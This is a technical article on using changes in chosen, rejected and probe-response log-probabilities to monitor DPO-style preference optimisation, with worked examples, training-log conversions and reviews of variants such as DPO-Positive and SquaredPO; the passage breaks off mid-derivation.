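# Changes in chosen and rejected log-probabilities as a check on preference optimisation

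## The four quantities and how they are computed

Preference optimisation is a late stage in training a language model. The model learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt. In each pair, a person or another model has marked one answer as better. The best-known method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), widens the gap between the probabilities the model gives to the better and worse answers.

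One way to monitor preference optimisation is to have the model write answers and a judge compare them, but this is slow and can be expensive. A cheaper way is to take a fixed set of answers and track how probable each one is under successive checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training). Training software computes most of these numbers anyway. It is harder to tell how much they indicate about the model's quality, and that requires knowing exactly what they measure.

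### The log-probability of a response

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each position the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

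Here $\pi$ is the model, $x$ the prompt, $y$ a response of $T$ tokens, and $y_{<t}$ the tokens before position $t$. The logarithm is natural. For example, if a response has three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.1 and 0.8, their product is 0.04. Their logarithms are −0.693, −2.303 and −0.223, which add up to −3.219, the logarithm of 0.04.

Log-probabilities are never above zero, and the closer they are to zero, the more probable the text. Most responses are dozens or hundreds of tokens long, so a log-probability of −80 is not unusual, although it corresponds to a probability of about one in 10³⁵. Differences are easier to interpret than single values. A rise of 1 makes a response about 2.7 times as probable, and a fall of 6 makes it about 400 times less probable.

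### From preference pairs to the DPO loss

A preference pair consists of a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) start from a model that has learned to imitate good answers through supervised fine-tuning (SFT). This SFT model writes two answers to each prompt, and a person picks one. A frozen copy of the SFT model serves as the reference model, and changes during training are measured against it. If the SFT model that wrote the answers in a public dataset is not available, Rafailov and colleagues train a substitute reference model to imitate the chosen responses.

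Earlier methods first trained a separate reward model, which gives each answer a score $r(x,y)$. They then used reinforcement learning to raise the average score, with a penalty for drifting away from the reference model. A parameter β sets the weight of the penalty. Rafailov and colleagues built DPO on the fact that this problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{Z(x)}$$

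The best model is the reference model with each response reweighted by its reward, and $Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Computing $Z(x)$ would require a sum over every possible response, which is hopeless in practice. Preference data, however, only concern differences between rewards. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons, the probability that a person prefers one answer to another is $\sigma$ of the difference between their rewards, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Both answers have the same prompt, so the term with $Z(x)$ cancels. With the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, in the place of $\pi^*$, the DPO loss for one pair is

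$$\ell = -\log \sigma\big(\hat r(y_w) - \hat r(y_l)\big), \qquad \hat r(y) = \beta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \beta \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

where $y_w$ is the chosen response and $y_l$ the rejected one. The quantity $\hat r(y)$, β times the log-ratio of the two models' probabilities, is the implicit reward of a response: DPO treats it as the score that a reward model would have given.

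### The four quantities

Write $d(y)$ for the change in the log-probability of a response since the reference model:

$$d(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

For $N$ preference pairs, and $M$ probe responses $u_j$ (fixed texts, unrelated to the answers in the pairs, that the model never trains on), the four quantities are

$$\Delta\text{chosen} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} d(y_{w,i}) \qquad \Delta\text{rejected} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} d(y_{l,i})$$

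$$\Delta\text{margin} = \Delta\text{chosen} - \Delta\text{rejected} \qquad \Delta\text{others} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} d(u_j)$$

Δothers measures spillover, the change in log-probability of text that the training had no reason to affect. The definitions follow *Gradient-Gated DPO* (Mouiche and Bahi, 2026), except that Δchosen here covers only the original chosen answers, while the paper's protocol groups them with paraphrased and reformatted versions. The subtraction that gives Δmargin is valid only when all its terms come from the same pairs.

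Now put $d$ into the loss. For a single pair with margin change $m = d(y_w) - d(y_l)$,

$$\ell = -\log \sigma(\beta m)$$

and nothing else about the model enters. Add 10 to both log-probabilities, or take 50 from both, and the loss stays where it was. The probe responses do not occur in the formula at all.

In an invented example, the reference model assigns log-probabilities of −80 to a chosen response, −85 to the rejected response and −60 to a probe response. Two checkpoints from different training runs then score the same three responses.

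| | Reference | Checkpoint A | Checkpoint B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen response | −80 | −86 | −76 |
| Rejected response | −85 | −105 | −95 |
| Probe response | −60 | −82 | −61 |
| Δchosen | 0 | −6 | +4 |
| Δrejected | 0 | −20 | −10 |
| Δmargin | 0 | +14 | +14 |
| Δothers | 0 | −22 | −1 |
| DPO loss (β = 0.1) | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.22 |

The two checkpoints have the same loss, but checkpoint A gives the chosen response about 400 times less probability than the reference model did, while checkpoint B gives it about 55 times more. The probability of the probe response has hardly changed under B but has collapsed under A. Further training on the pair won't necessarily reverse the drops under A, because the gradient of the DPO loss is weighted by $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)$, which is large when the model orders a pair wrongly and shrinks as the margin grows. At both checkpoints the weight is about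 0.02.

Checkpoint A is not a far-fetched case. Lambert, in *Lecture 6*, of his course on post-training, uses a DPO run of the one-billion-parameter model Olmo to illustrate a margin that widens while the chosen log-probability drifts down. The manual page for DPO in the training library TRL, Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, goes further and describes the suppression of rejected responses, rather than a gain for the chosen ones, as the typical way in which DPO widens the gap. (How a step meant to raise the chosen response can end up lowering it depends on how far the gradients of the two responses overlap.)

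The probabilities of all possible responses to a prompt add up to one, so a model cannot make every response less probable. If the chosen and rejected responses both become less probable, some other responses must become more probable. The loss for a pair contains only these two responses, so it does not determine which others gain. The four quantities narrow this down a little, because Δothers covers some of the remaining responses, but they do not fully identify where the probability went.

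The loss on each pair depends only on that pair's margin. The loss over a dataset is the mean of $-\log\sigma(\beta m_i)$, and because this function is curved, the mean depends on the spread of the margins as well as their average. With β = 0.1 and two pairs that both have a margin change of 14, the mean loss is 0.22. If one pair has a change of 28 and the other 0, Δmargin is still 14, but the mean loss is 0.38. Mouiche and Bahi make the same point about the weight in the gradient, which they compute for each pair before averaging. Δmargin and the loss can therefore move in ways that look contradictory when the margins differ between pairs.

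### Scoring a fixed set of responses

The measurement itself is simple, and most of the work lies in keeping everything except the model constant.

1. Set aside a collection of preference pairs that the training run will not use, and a collection of probe responses with their prompts. Store the exact text, including any chat template (the markers that show where each speaker's turn begins and ends).
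2. Feed each prompt and its response to the reference model in a single pass. The model generates nothing. At every position it receives the true earlier tokens, a practice called teacher forcing, and the scoring program reads off the log-probability of the token that actually comes next.
3. Add up these values over the tokens of the response and save one number per response. The reference model is frozen, so this has to happen only once.
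4. Do the same with each checkpoint, on the same texts and with the same settings. Dropout, the random switching-off of units that some training uses, must be off, or the scores will carry noise.
5. Subtract the reference score from the checkpoint score, response by response. Save these individual differences.
6. Average the differences over the chosen, the rejected and the probe responses, and subtract the second average from the first to get Δmargin.

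Because the texts are fixed, any difference in scores between two checkpoints comes from the model. This makes checkpoints easier to compare than when judging generated answers, where both the model and the text change. The main limitation is that the scores are for answers somebody else chose, and the model might write something quite different.

### Choices that change the numbers

The standard DPO loss uses the sum of the log-probabilities over a response. Some people prefer the mean per token, because the sum grows with the length of the text. The margin can shrink by one measure and grow by the other. Suppose the log-probability of a 300-token chosen response falls by 30 and that of a 100-token rejected response falls by 20. By the sum, the margin has shrunk by 10. Per token, the chosen response has fallen by 0.1 and the rejected one by 0.2, so the margin has grown by 0.1. The sum shows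 what the standard loss responds to, while the per-token mean is easier to compare between datasets with responses of different lengths. Length also matters when comparing Δothers with Δchosen, because a drop of 22 is a much larger change per token for a 20-token probe than for a 500-token response.

Software offers both summed and averaged log-probabilities. According to PyTorch's documentation, SimPO, a relative of DPO, uses the average log-probability of a sequence as its implicit reward. NVIDIA's *Source code for nemo_rl.algorithms.dpo* has a setting named `preference_average_log_probs`. TRL has a length-normalised DPO loss called `sigmoid_norm`. Its `ld_alpha` option gives less weight to the part of the longer response past the length of the shorter one. Curves from runs with these options can't be compared with curves from standard DPO until someone has checked the units.

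The log-probability of a response should leave out the prompt and the padding (filler tokens that bring the texts in a batch to equal length), so both are masked. Mouiche and Bahi exclude both when they compute their statistics on rejected responses. Including the prompt by mistake is hard to notice, because it adds the same term, the prompt's log-probability, to the chosen and rejected scores, and that term cancels in Δmargin and in the loss. Δchosen and Δrejected, however, are then off by the change in the prompt's log-probability. The template's end-of-answer marker also has a log-probability, so the scorer must count it at every checkpoint or at none.

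By default, TRL truncates each combined prompt and response to its first 1,024 tokens, so the logged values for long responses cover only the opening. A separate scoring script with a higher limit will give different values for those responses, even with the same model.

It also matters whether the pairs come from the training data. Training acts directly on those pairs, so a large margin there may reflect memorisation, while held-out pairs show whether the change carries over to answers the model wasn't trained on. Training logs are also noisier, because they average over whichever pairs came up in the last few steps, and a batch with long answers lowers the mean log-probability even if the model hasn't changed. Subtracting the reference score for each pair removes most, but not all, of this effect. TRL doesn't evaluate on held-out data unless the user asks for it, so a default run produces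 only the training curves.

The differences also depend on which model is the reference. In the invented example, suppose that the model before SFT had scored the chosen response at −95. Measured from that model, checkpoint A has a Δchosen of +9 instead of −6, because the gain from SFT outweighs the loss from DPO. Both figures are correct, but the +9 includes the effect of SFT. The starting checkpoint is therefore the natural reference for judging preference optimisation alone, and TRL uses it by default. However, TRL's `sync_ref_model` option updates the reference during training by mixing in the current model, by default every 512 steps. With that option on, the logged differences no longer measure the distance from the starting checkpoint. They can be small even when the model has moved far from it, because the reference has moved too.

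A single outlier can make the mean misleading. If 99 chosen responses each gain 1 in log-probability and one loses 201, Δchosen is about −1, even though nearly all the chosen responses became more likely. Such outliers are usually long responses, because their summed log-probabilities can change the most. The median and the share of chosen responses that rose should therefore be reported alongside the mean. Both are calculated from the individual differences, which is why the procedure above saves them.

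With so many choices, a Δ value is hard to use without its protocol. Mouiche and Bahi report a Δchosen of −11.90 for standard DPO on Pythia-410M in their main results, but −4.84 in a later experiment with the same model and training budget, which they call directly comparable. Both values are clearly negative, but they differ by a factor of more than two, so any comparison between a new method and standard DPO depends on which value is used as the baseline.

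### Reading the values from training logs

Most people will see these quantities in a training log rather than compute them themselves. The code that Rafailov and colleagues published with DPO returned the implicit rewards along with the loss, and current libraries do much the same. The names below come from the current TRL documentation.

| Name in the log | What it contains | How to convert it |
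|---|---|---|
| `rewards/chosen` | Mean implicit reward of the chosen responses | Divide by β to get Δchosen |
| `rewards/rejected` | Mean implicit reward of the rejected responses | Divide by β to get Δrejected |
| `rewards/margins` | Mean difference between the two rewards | Divide by β to get Δmargin |
| `rewards/accuracies` | Share of pairs in which the chosen response has the higher reward | None |
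| `logps/chosen`, `logps/rejected` | Mean log-probability under the current model | Subtract the reference model's mean score |

The default β in TRL is 0.1, so with default settings a logged reward of −0.6 means a Δchosen of −6. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.5 for summarisation, where the same reward would mean a Δchosen of only −1.2. Reward curves from runs with different β are therefore not directly comparable, even when plotted on the same chart.

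The accuracy figure counts the pairs whose margin has grown relative to the reference model. The name is misleading because the rejected response in such a pair can still be more probable than the chosen one. For example, if the reference scores are −90 for the chosen response and −80 for the rejected one, and a checkpoint gives −88 and −84, the pair counts as correct because its margin has risen from −10 to −4.

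In at least one run, the entries named `logps` are sums of log-probabilities over whole responses, averaged over the evaluation set. TRL describes them as an average log-probability assigned to the tokens of a completion, which can be read as a per-token mean. However, a user's log in TRL's format on AlphaNeural, a site that lists models, shows chosen log-probabilities near −1,200, which is far too low for a per-token mean.

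The same log can be used to check the conversion. Between steps 10 and 20, the chosen reward rises by 1.268, from 0.811 to 2.079, and the chosen log-probability rises by 12.68, from −1,201.92 to −1,189.24. Dividing the first gain by the second gives 0.1, which must be β. At step 40, the rewards are 3.315 for the chosen responses and 2.034 for the rejected ones. Dividing these by β gives a Δchosen of +33.1, a Δrejected of +20.3 and a Δmargin of +12.8, so the rejected responses also gained probability in this run. Subtracting Δchosen from the logged chosen log-probability gives the reference model's score, which is −1,210.0 at every logged step from 10 to 40. If this value varied, either the reference model or the evaluation set would have changed during the run.

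This run also shows how the spread of margins across pairs affects the loss. From step 40 to step 50, the mean reward margin rises from 1.281 to 1.327, but the validation loss also rises, from 0.484 to 0.514. Someone who watched only the margin would have thought that step 50 was an improvement. If every pair had the average margin, the standard loss at step 40 would be about 0.25, half the logged value. The loss is higher probably because the margin had moved the wrong way in about one pair in six, as the accuracy of 83 per cent at that step indicates, and such pairs add a lot to the loss. This is one user's run and doesn't prove anything about DPO in general.

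Other libraries use similar names with small differences. Twinkle's *DPOMetric* also records the reference model's log-probabilities, so Δchosen and Δrejected can be computed by subtraction, without β. The sample output in Thinking Machines' *dpo guide*, written for the company's training service Tinker, doesn't match the guide's own definition of the margin. The guide defines the margin as the average difference between the chosen and rejected rewards. The sample lists a chosen reward of 0.0536, a rejected reward of 0.0322 and a margin of 0.0021, but the difference between those rewards is about 0.021, about ten times the listed margin.

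The logged loss, 0.6838, helps to decide between them. The mean loss can never be lower than the loss at the mean margin, which would be 0.692 for a margin of 0.0021. So, if all the figures come from the same pairs, the two rewards are on the scale that the loss uses, and the entry called margin has been multiplied by an extra 0.1. It is therefore better to start from the rewards when converting such a log.

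TRL's list of metrics does not include Δothers. To compute it, a user could format unrelated probe responses as preference pairs, pass them to TRL as an additional named evaluation set, and divide the resulting rewards by β. Otherwise, the user needs a separate script to score the probe responses.

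## Near-identical mathematics answers: early findings that chosen responses lose probability

The invented checkpoint A widened the margin while the chosen response lost probability. In their 2024 paper *Smaug*, Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues described the same pattern in real training runs and proposed a modified loss, DPO-Positive, to prevent it. They suspected that the pattern was caused by preference pairs whose two answers differ by only a few tokens. Such pairs are easy to make in mathematics, where changing one number in a correct solution is enough to produce a rejected response.

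### Which tokens lose probability

A chosen solution might contain "6 × 8 = 48, so the total cost is", and the rejected solution might be a copy with 46 in place of 48. The DPO gradient pushes up the log-probability of every token in the chosen solution and pushes down that of every token in the rejected one, with equal weight.

For the tokens before the changed number, the two pushes cancel exactly, because those tokens and everything before them are the same in both responses. *TAB-PO* (2026), a paper on training models to produce structured output, points out that if the model is unsure of these shared tokens after SFT, DPO does nothing directly to make them more probable. Their probabilities can still drift, since updates for other tokens change the same parameters.

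At the changed number, the loss raises the probability of 48 and lowers that of 46 after an identical prefix, as intended. The problem arises at the words that follow, which are the same in both solutions but come after 48 in one and 46 in the other. The loss raises the probability of "so" after 48 and lowers it after 46, but the model computes these two predictions in nearly the same way.

Which push is stronger depends on the probability the model assigns to the token in each solution. A token's log-probability changes with its own raw score at a rate of 1 − p, where p is the token's probability. Suppose the model gives "so" a probability of 0.9 after the correct number and 0.6 after the wrong one. The upward push is then 0.1 and the downward push 0.4. If both predictions used the same raw score, "so" would lose probability in both solutions. Real models don't share everything between the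 two contexts, so this example overstates the effect, but a small loss on each of fifty later tokens can easily outweigh the gain on 48. This is an extreme case of the gradient overlap that also makes both curves fall together in summarisation runs.

Δmargin barely reflects a fall in log-probability that both answers share. *Projected Distillation* (2026) compared the likelihood shift over whole edited answers with the shift over the edited parts alone. The edited parts accounted for 94 to 95 per cent of the whole-answer shift, and the shared tokens after an edit accounted for the rest. However, shared tokens can still lower Δchosen considerably if their log-probabilities fall by similar amounts in both answers, because this hardly changes the difference between them.

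*Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) found that token probabilities in Mistral-7B and Tulu-2-7B generally fell after DPO, with a small share of tokens changing far more than the rest. This is consistent with the general pattern, though the analysis was not limited to near-identical pairs.

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, tested whether similar wording predicts a fall in the probability of chosen responses. They ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback, a general instruction dataset, by edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one answer into the other. They then trained models of one to eight billion parameters on 512 pairs from each of five points in the ranking. The chosen responses gained probability in almost every subset, whether the pairs were close or far apart, so edit distance is a poor general warning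 sign. A measure of similarity based on the model's internal representations did predict which subsets would lose probability. The edit-distance result may not apply to solutions that differ by a single number, because Razin and colleagues used the pairs as the dataset supplied them, and even the closest may differ by much more than that.

### DPO-Positive: a floor under the chosen response

DPO-Positive adds a penalty that applies whenever the chosen response is less probable than it was under the reference model. With $d(y)$ again standing for the change in log-probability since the reference model, the loss for one pair is

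$$\ell_{\text{DPOP}} = -\log \sigma\Big(\beta\big[\,d(y_w) - d(y_l) - \lambda \max(0,\, -d(y_w))\,\big]\Big)$$

The parameter λ sets the strength of the penalty, and Pal and colleagues used whole numbers from 5 to 500, according to *Understanding the Logic of Direct Preference Alignment through Logic* (2024). If the chosen response's log-probability is at or above its reference level, the penalty is zero and the loss is the ordinary DPO loss. Below that level, each unit of log-probability the chosen response loses counts 1 + λ times. With λ = 5, the rejected response's log-probability has to fall by 6 to make up for a fall of 1 in the chosen response's.

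This separates the two checkpoints, which had the same loss under DPO. Checkpoint A had a Δchosen of −6 and a Δmargin of +14, so with λ = 5 the bracket becomes 14 − 30 = −16. With β = 0.1, its loss rises from 0.22 under DPO to 1.78. Checkpoint B's loss stays at 0.22 because its chosen response gained probability.

However, the penalty only discourages the chosen response's total log-probability from falling below its starting level, so a gain on one token can hide a loss on another. It gives the model no extra reason to raise the total above that level. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, object that DPO-Positive's loss, like DPO's, can still be minimised just by pushing the rejected response's probability towards zero. In a toy task with four prompts and four possible answers each, they found that DPO-Positive left one chosen answer at almost exactly its original probability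 and failed to suppress some answers outside the training pairs.

The floor worked as intended in a real language model. Cho and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has half a billion parameters, for 100 epochs (passes through the data) on one per cent of UltraFeedback. The chosen responses lost probability under DPO but gained it under DPO-Positive.

The effect on accuracy is much less clear. Cho and colleagues also trained the same model on UltraInteract, a set of reasoning pairs, and tested it on grade-school word problems from GSM8K. It solved 27.45 per cent after DPO and 29.04 per cent after DPO-Positive. They ran each configuration once, and with about 1,300 test problems each figure has a sampling error of about 1.2 points, so the difference could be due to chance. On IFEval, a test of instruction following, DPO-Positive scored 1.2 points above DPO with the half-billion-parameter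 model but 0.3 points below it with a seven-billion-parameter one. Cho and colleagues didn't select pairs with near-identical answers, and the penalty may matter more when the two answers differ by only one number.

### Adding a likelihood term: the GSM8K results

Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, found that chosen solutions lost probability even though neither solution in a pair was an edited copy of the other. They used Llama-2-70B-Chat to write 30 solutions to each of the roughly 7,500 GSM8K training problems. They then paired solutions that reached the right final answer with solutions that did not, which gave 55,000 to 60,000 pairs.

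Their remedy was to add the loss used in SFT, averaged per token, on the chosen solution:

$$\ell = \ell_{\text{DPO}} - \alpha\,\frac{\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{|y_w|}$$

Here $|y_w|$ is the number of tokens in the chosen solution, and Pang and colleagues settled on α = 1. Unlike the penalty in DPO-Positive, this term continues to push up the chosen solution's log-probability after it exceeds its value under the reference model.

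On GSM8K, the chosen solutions became more probable in training with the term and less probable in training without it. The drop was larger when DPO started from a model that had already undergone SFT on those solutions. The margin kept growing in all four runs, so the margin alone would not have shown a difference. The table shows test accuracy in per cent after one round of training.

| Training of Llama-2-70B-Chat | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge | MATH |
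|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6 | 77.8 | 12.5 |
| SFT on chosen solutions | 65.2 | 79.8 | 16.8 |
| DPO | 61.8 | 82.8 | 12.4 |
| SFT on chosen solutions, then DPO | 60.3 | 83.5 | 10.5 |
| DPO with the likelihood term | 73.1 | 84.8 | 17.7 |

Pang and colleagues then repeated the procedure with new pairs from each new model and reached 81.6 per cent on GSM8K after four rounds.

DPO with the added term scored 11 points higher on GSM8K than DPO without it, but the results on other datasets make it harder to credit this large gap to the rise in Δchosen. Under plain DPO, the chosen log-probabilities barely rose on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, and on MATH, a set of competition problems. Accuracy rose by five points on ARC-Challenge and not at all on MATH, so a nearly flat Δchosen was compatible with both outcomes. A rise in Δchosen is also not sufficient for high accuracy.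 SFT on the chosen GSM8K solutions made them more probable, but the rejected solutions rose almost as far, and accuracy reached only 65.2 per cent. The added term also trains the model directly on correct solutions, as well as keeping their log-probability up. The GSM8K result therefore shows that the combined loss works better than either part, but not that the falling log-probability caused the lower accuracy.

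Cho and colleagues did not find this benefit with their much smaller model. DPO with a likelihood term scored 26.91 per cent on GSM8K, slightly below plain DPO, although this difference is also within the noise. Pang and colleagues had already doubted whether the term is necessary when the training answers come from sources other than the model itself, as in UltraInteract.

Cho and colleagues criticise the likelihood term for dominating training. With β = 0.1 and α = 1, they calculate that it pushes on the chosen response at least ten times as strongly as the DPO term. But their formula uses the summed log-probability, and the criticism is much weaker against the loss that Pang and colleagues used, which divides by length. For a 100-token solution, the divided term has a weight of 0.01, while the DPO term's weight starts at 0.05, so the likelihood term dominates only after the margin has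 grown by about 22.

### How a fall can be correct

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, took a different view and argued that chosen responses should be expected to lose probability. Their argument begins with the exact solution behind DPO, in which the best model reweights each response of the reference model by its reward. Taking logarithms of that solution gives the change in log-probability at the optimum:

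$$d^*(y) = \frac{r(x,y)}{\beta} - \log Z(x), \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

A response gains probability only if its reward is above a threshold, $\beta \log Z(x)$, which is never lower than the average reward of the reference model's own answers. A preference label only shows that the chosen response is better than one alternative, so a mediocre answer can be chosen over a bad one and still be below the threshold.

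Suppose that a prompt has just three possible answers, and β = 1.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference probability | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Reward | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Probability × $e^{\text{reward}}$ | 3.69 | 0.82 | 0.20 |
| Optimal probability | 0.78 | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| Change in log-probability | +0.45 | −0.55 | −1.55 |

The third row adds up to $Z$ = 4.71, whose logarithm is 1.55, so only an answer with a reward above 1.55 gains probability. For the pair in which B is chosen and C rejected, Δmargin at the optimum is +1, the difference in reward, and Δchosen is −0.55. This is the same pattern as at checkpoint A, although the model is exactly what the method is supposed to produce.

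A second result concerns averages. If $y$ is a random sample from the reference model, then for any trained model

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[d(y)\big] = -\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta\big) \le 0$$

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence on the right measures how much two distributions differ and is zero only when they are the same, so any change to the model makes the reference model's own samples less probable on average. In the example, 0.5 × 0.45 − 0.3 × 0.55 − 0.2 × 1.55 comes to −0.25.

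This average covers all samples, but Δchosen covers only the chosen responses. In the example, if each pair consists of two different answers drawn from the reference model and the better one is always chosen, Δchosen at the optimum is +0.26. Rafailov and colleagues extend the argument to Δchosen by also assuming that the reference model underwent SFT on the chosen responses alone and matches their distribution. The chosen responses then behave like samples from the reference model, so Δchosen must be negative if the model changes at all.

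They checked this in 2024 with Pythia-2.8B on TL;DR, a dataset of summaries of Reddit posts. When SFT came first, the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected summaries both fell while the margin grew. Without SFT, the average showed little trend and the chosen rewards stayed above zero. The steeper fall that Pang and colleagues saw after SFT is consistent with this. But SFT can't be the whole explanation, because Razin and colleagues found that the chosen response lost probability even without SFT, in base models trained on one prompt with single-token answers.

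The result about averages also offers limited reassurance, because it holds for bad models as well as good ones. If the optimal probabilities of A and C are swapped, so that the worst answer gets 0.78, the average change is still negative, at −1.12. The size of the fall on the reference model's samples shows how far the model has moved, but not whether it has improved. Rafailov and colleagues caution that moving probability from all the training data to responses outside it could lead to overfitting.

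### Do mathematics pairs meet the assumptions?

For the argument to excuse a fall, training must come close to the optimum in the formula, and the chosen responses must have rewards below the threshold. Mathematics pairs that differ in correctness fail the second requirement. Let the reward be 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one, and let $p$ be the probability that the reference model solves the problem. The change for every correct solution at the optimum is then

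$$d^*(\text{correct}) = -\log\big(p + (1-p)\,e^{-1/\beta}\big) \ge 0$$

With β = 0.1 this is almost exactly −log p. If the reference model solves a problem half the time, every correct solution should double in probability. No correct solution should ever become less likely. Nor should a chosen response with the highest available reward, because the threshold can't exceed that reward.

The argument still fails if the reference model has had SFT on the chosen solutions. If SFT worked perfectly, the reference model would write only correct solutions, so $p$ would be 1 and the optimum would be to change nothing. If the reference model still makes mistakes, it does not match the distribution of the chosen solutions. A clumsy but correct solution might rightly lose probability if clear or short solutions earned a higher reward, but Pang and colleagues labelled their solutions by the final answer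 alone, so the formula does not predict the fall they saw on GSM8K under plain DPO. The argument suits TL;DR better, since a chosen summary was only preferred to one other and may not be very good.

The first requirement is also a problem because the optimum in the formula assumes a reward defined on every possible response, while DPO trains on only a finite set of pairs. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) shows that a model can reach the best achievable DPO loss while giving the chosen responses almost no probability. In the three-answer example, a model trained only to prefer B over C could reach the desired margin of 1 while giving nearly all the probability to A, or to a useless fourth answer, and its loss would be the same.

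The paper analyses a simplified model that ignores word order. In this model, if the two answers have the same length, DPO moves probability towards sequences that contain only the tokens most typical of the chosen answer compared with the rejected one. For the pair with 48 and 46, that would be a string of 48s. Language models are not that simple, but in later refusal training the lost probability went to harmful responses.

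### Divergences that resist displacement

The penalty and the likelihood term are both additions to the DPO loss. Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, instead changed the measure of distance from the reference model from which DPO is derived. The original derivation uses a KL divergence. A more general family, the f-divergences, has the form

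$$D_f = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, f(t_y), \qquad t_y = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

where $f$ is a function with $f(1) = 0$. Choosing $f(t) = t \log t$ gives the KL divergence. The corresponding loss for a pair is

$$\ell_f = -\log \sigma\big(\beta f'(t_w) - \beta f'(t_l)\big)$$

where $f'$ is the derivative, and $t_w$ and $t_l$ are the ratios for the chosen and rejected responses. For $t \log t$ the derivative is $\log t + 1$, the ones cancel, and the DPO loss comes back.

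For well-behaved functions $f$, the derivation works exactly when $f'(t)$ goes to minus infinity as $t$ approaches zero, because otherwise the optimal model could give some responses a probability of zero. Earlier work also required $f$ to be convex (curved upwards everywhere), but Pipano and colleagues prove that this is unnecessary.

Pipano and colleagues call $f$ displacement-resistant if its lowest point is at 1 or above. They derive this condition from the fact that these losses are the same whether the distance from the reference model covers all possible responses or only those in the dataset. In the second case, nothing keeps the probabilities of other responses close to the reference model's. Suppose that $f$ has its lowest point at $c \le 1$, and that some response outside the dataset has a reward at least as high as those inside it. Then the optimum for the restricted distance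 gives every response in the dataset, chosen or rejected, at most $c$ times its reference probability. For DPO, $c$ is $1/e$, about 0.37, so even the chosen responses lose at least 1 in log-probability. Pipano and colleagues prove that their condition is necessary to prevent displacement, but not that it is sufficient.

Their own loss, SquaredPO, uses $f(t) = \tfrac{1}{2}(\log t)^2$, which is lowest at 1. Its derivative is $\log t / t$, so the loss divides each log-ratio by the ratio. If a chosen response drops to half its reference probability, its log-ratio is doubled. The same weighting applies to rejected responses. The loss can still improve when both responses fall, as long as the rejected one falls further.

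This matches the experiments, in which Pipano and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on TL;DR for four epochs. The chosen summaries still lost probability under SquaredPO, but much less than under DPO. Under DPO, 99.63 per cent of the chosen summaries that lost probability in the first epoch lost more in each of the next three, compared with 4.21 per cent under SquaredPO.

They also measured the win rate, which is how often GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred the trained model's summary to the one from the model before training. The table includes χPO, an earlier variant whose $f$ has its lowest point between those of the other two.

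| Loss | Lowest point of f | Win rate after 1 epoch (%) | After 2 epochs (%) | After 4 epochs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.37 | 51.8 | 45.0 | 34.7 |
| χPO | 0.57 | 51.2 | 48.9 | 48.3 |
| SquaredPO | 1 | 50.8 | 50.6 | 51.0 |

After four epochs, the three losses rank in the order the theory suggests, although three losses on one dataset are not much of a test. SquaredPO's 51.0 per cent is barely better than no training, but it avoided the damage that DPO caused when training went on too long. Stopping DPO after one epoch worked just as well, within the margin of error.

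After one epoch of training, DPO did very slightly better than SquaredPO on two standard benchmarks for chat models, with scores of 29.6 against 29.2 per cent on the length-controlled version of AlpacaEval 2 and 7.925 against 7.924 out of 10 on MT-Bench. Pipano and colleagues used standard DPO settings and did not tune them for SquaredPO, so better settings might improve SquaredPO's results.

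## Summarisation runs in which both curves move together

Two solutions that differ by a single number share nearly all their wording, which explains why the chosen one's log-probability can fall along with the rejected one's. Two summaries of the same post usually share much less wording, but their log-probabilities also tend to move together. In *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) traced this to an overlap between the gradients of the two responses and called it gradient entanglement.

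Yuan and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DPO on the TL;DR dataset of Reddit summaries for one epoch with β = 0.1, scoring held-out pairs during training. The margin grew for both models. The chosen and rejected log-probabilities both drifted down for Llama-3, but both rose overall for Mistral, especially towards the end of training. However, later in the paper they write that both log-probabilities tend to fall under DPO and make no exception for Mistral, so the direction of the Mistral curves is less certain.

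Neither model had SFT on the summaries first, so Rafailov and colleagues' argument from averages doesn't explain the fall with Llama-3. Their point about mediocre chosen answers could still explain it.

### The change from one training step

The gradient of a log-probability has one entry for each parameter of the model. The entry is the rate at which the log-probability rises as that parameter increases. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients for the chosen and the rejected response. For a single pair with margin change $m$, the gradient of the DPO loss is

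$$\nabla \ell = -c\,(g_w - g_l), \qquad c = \beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)$$

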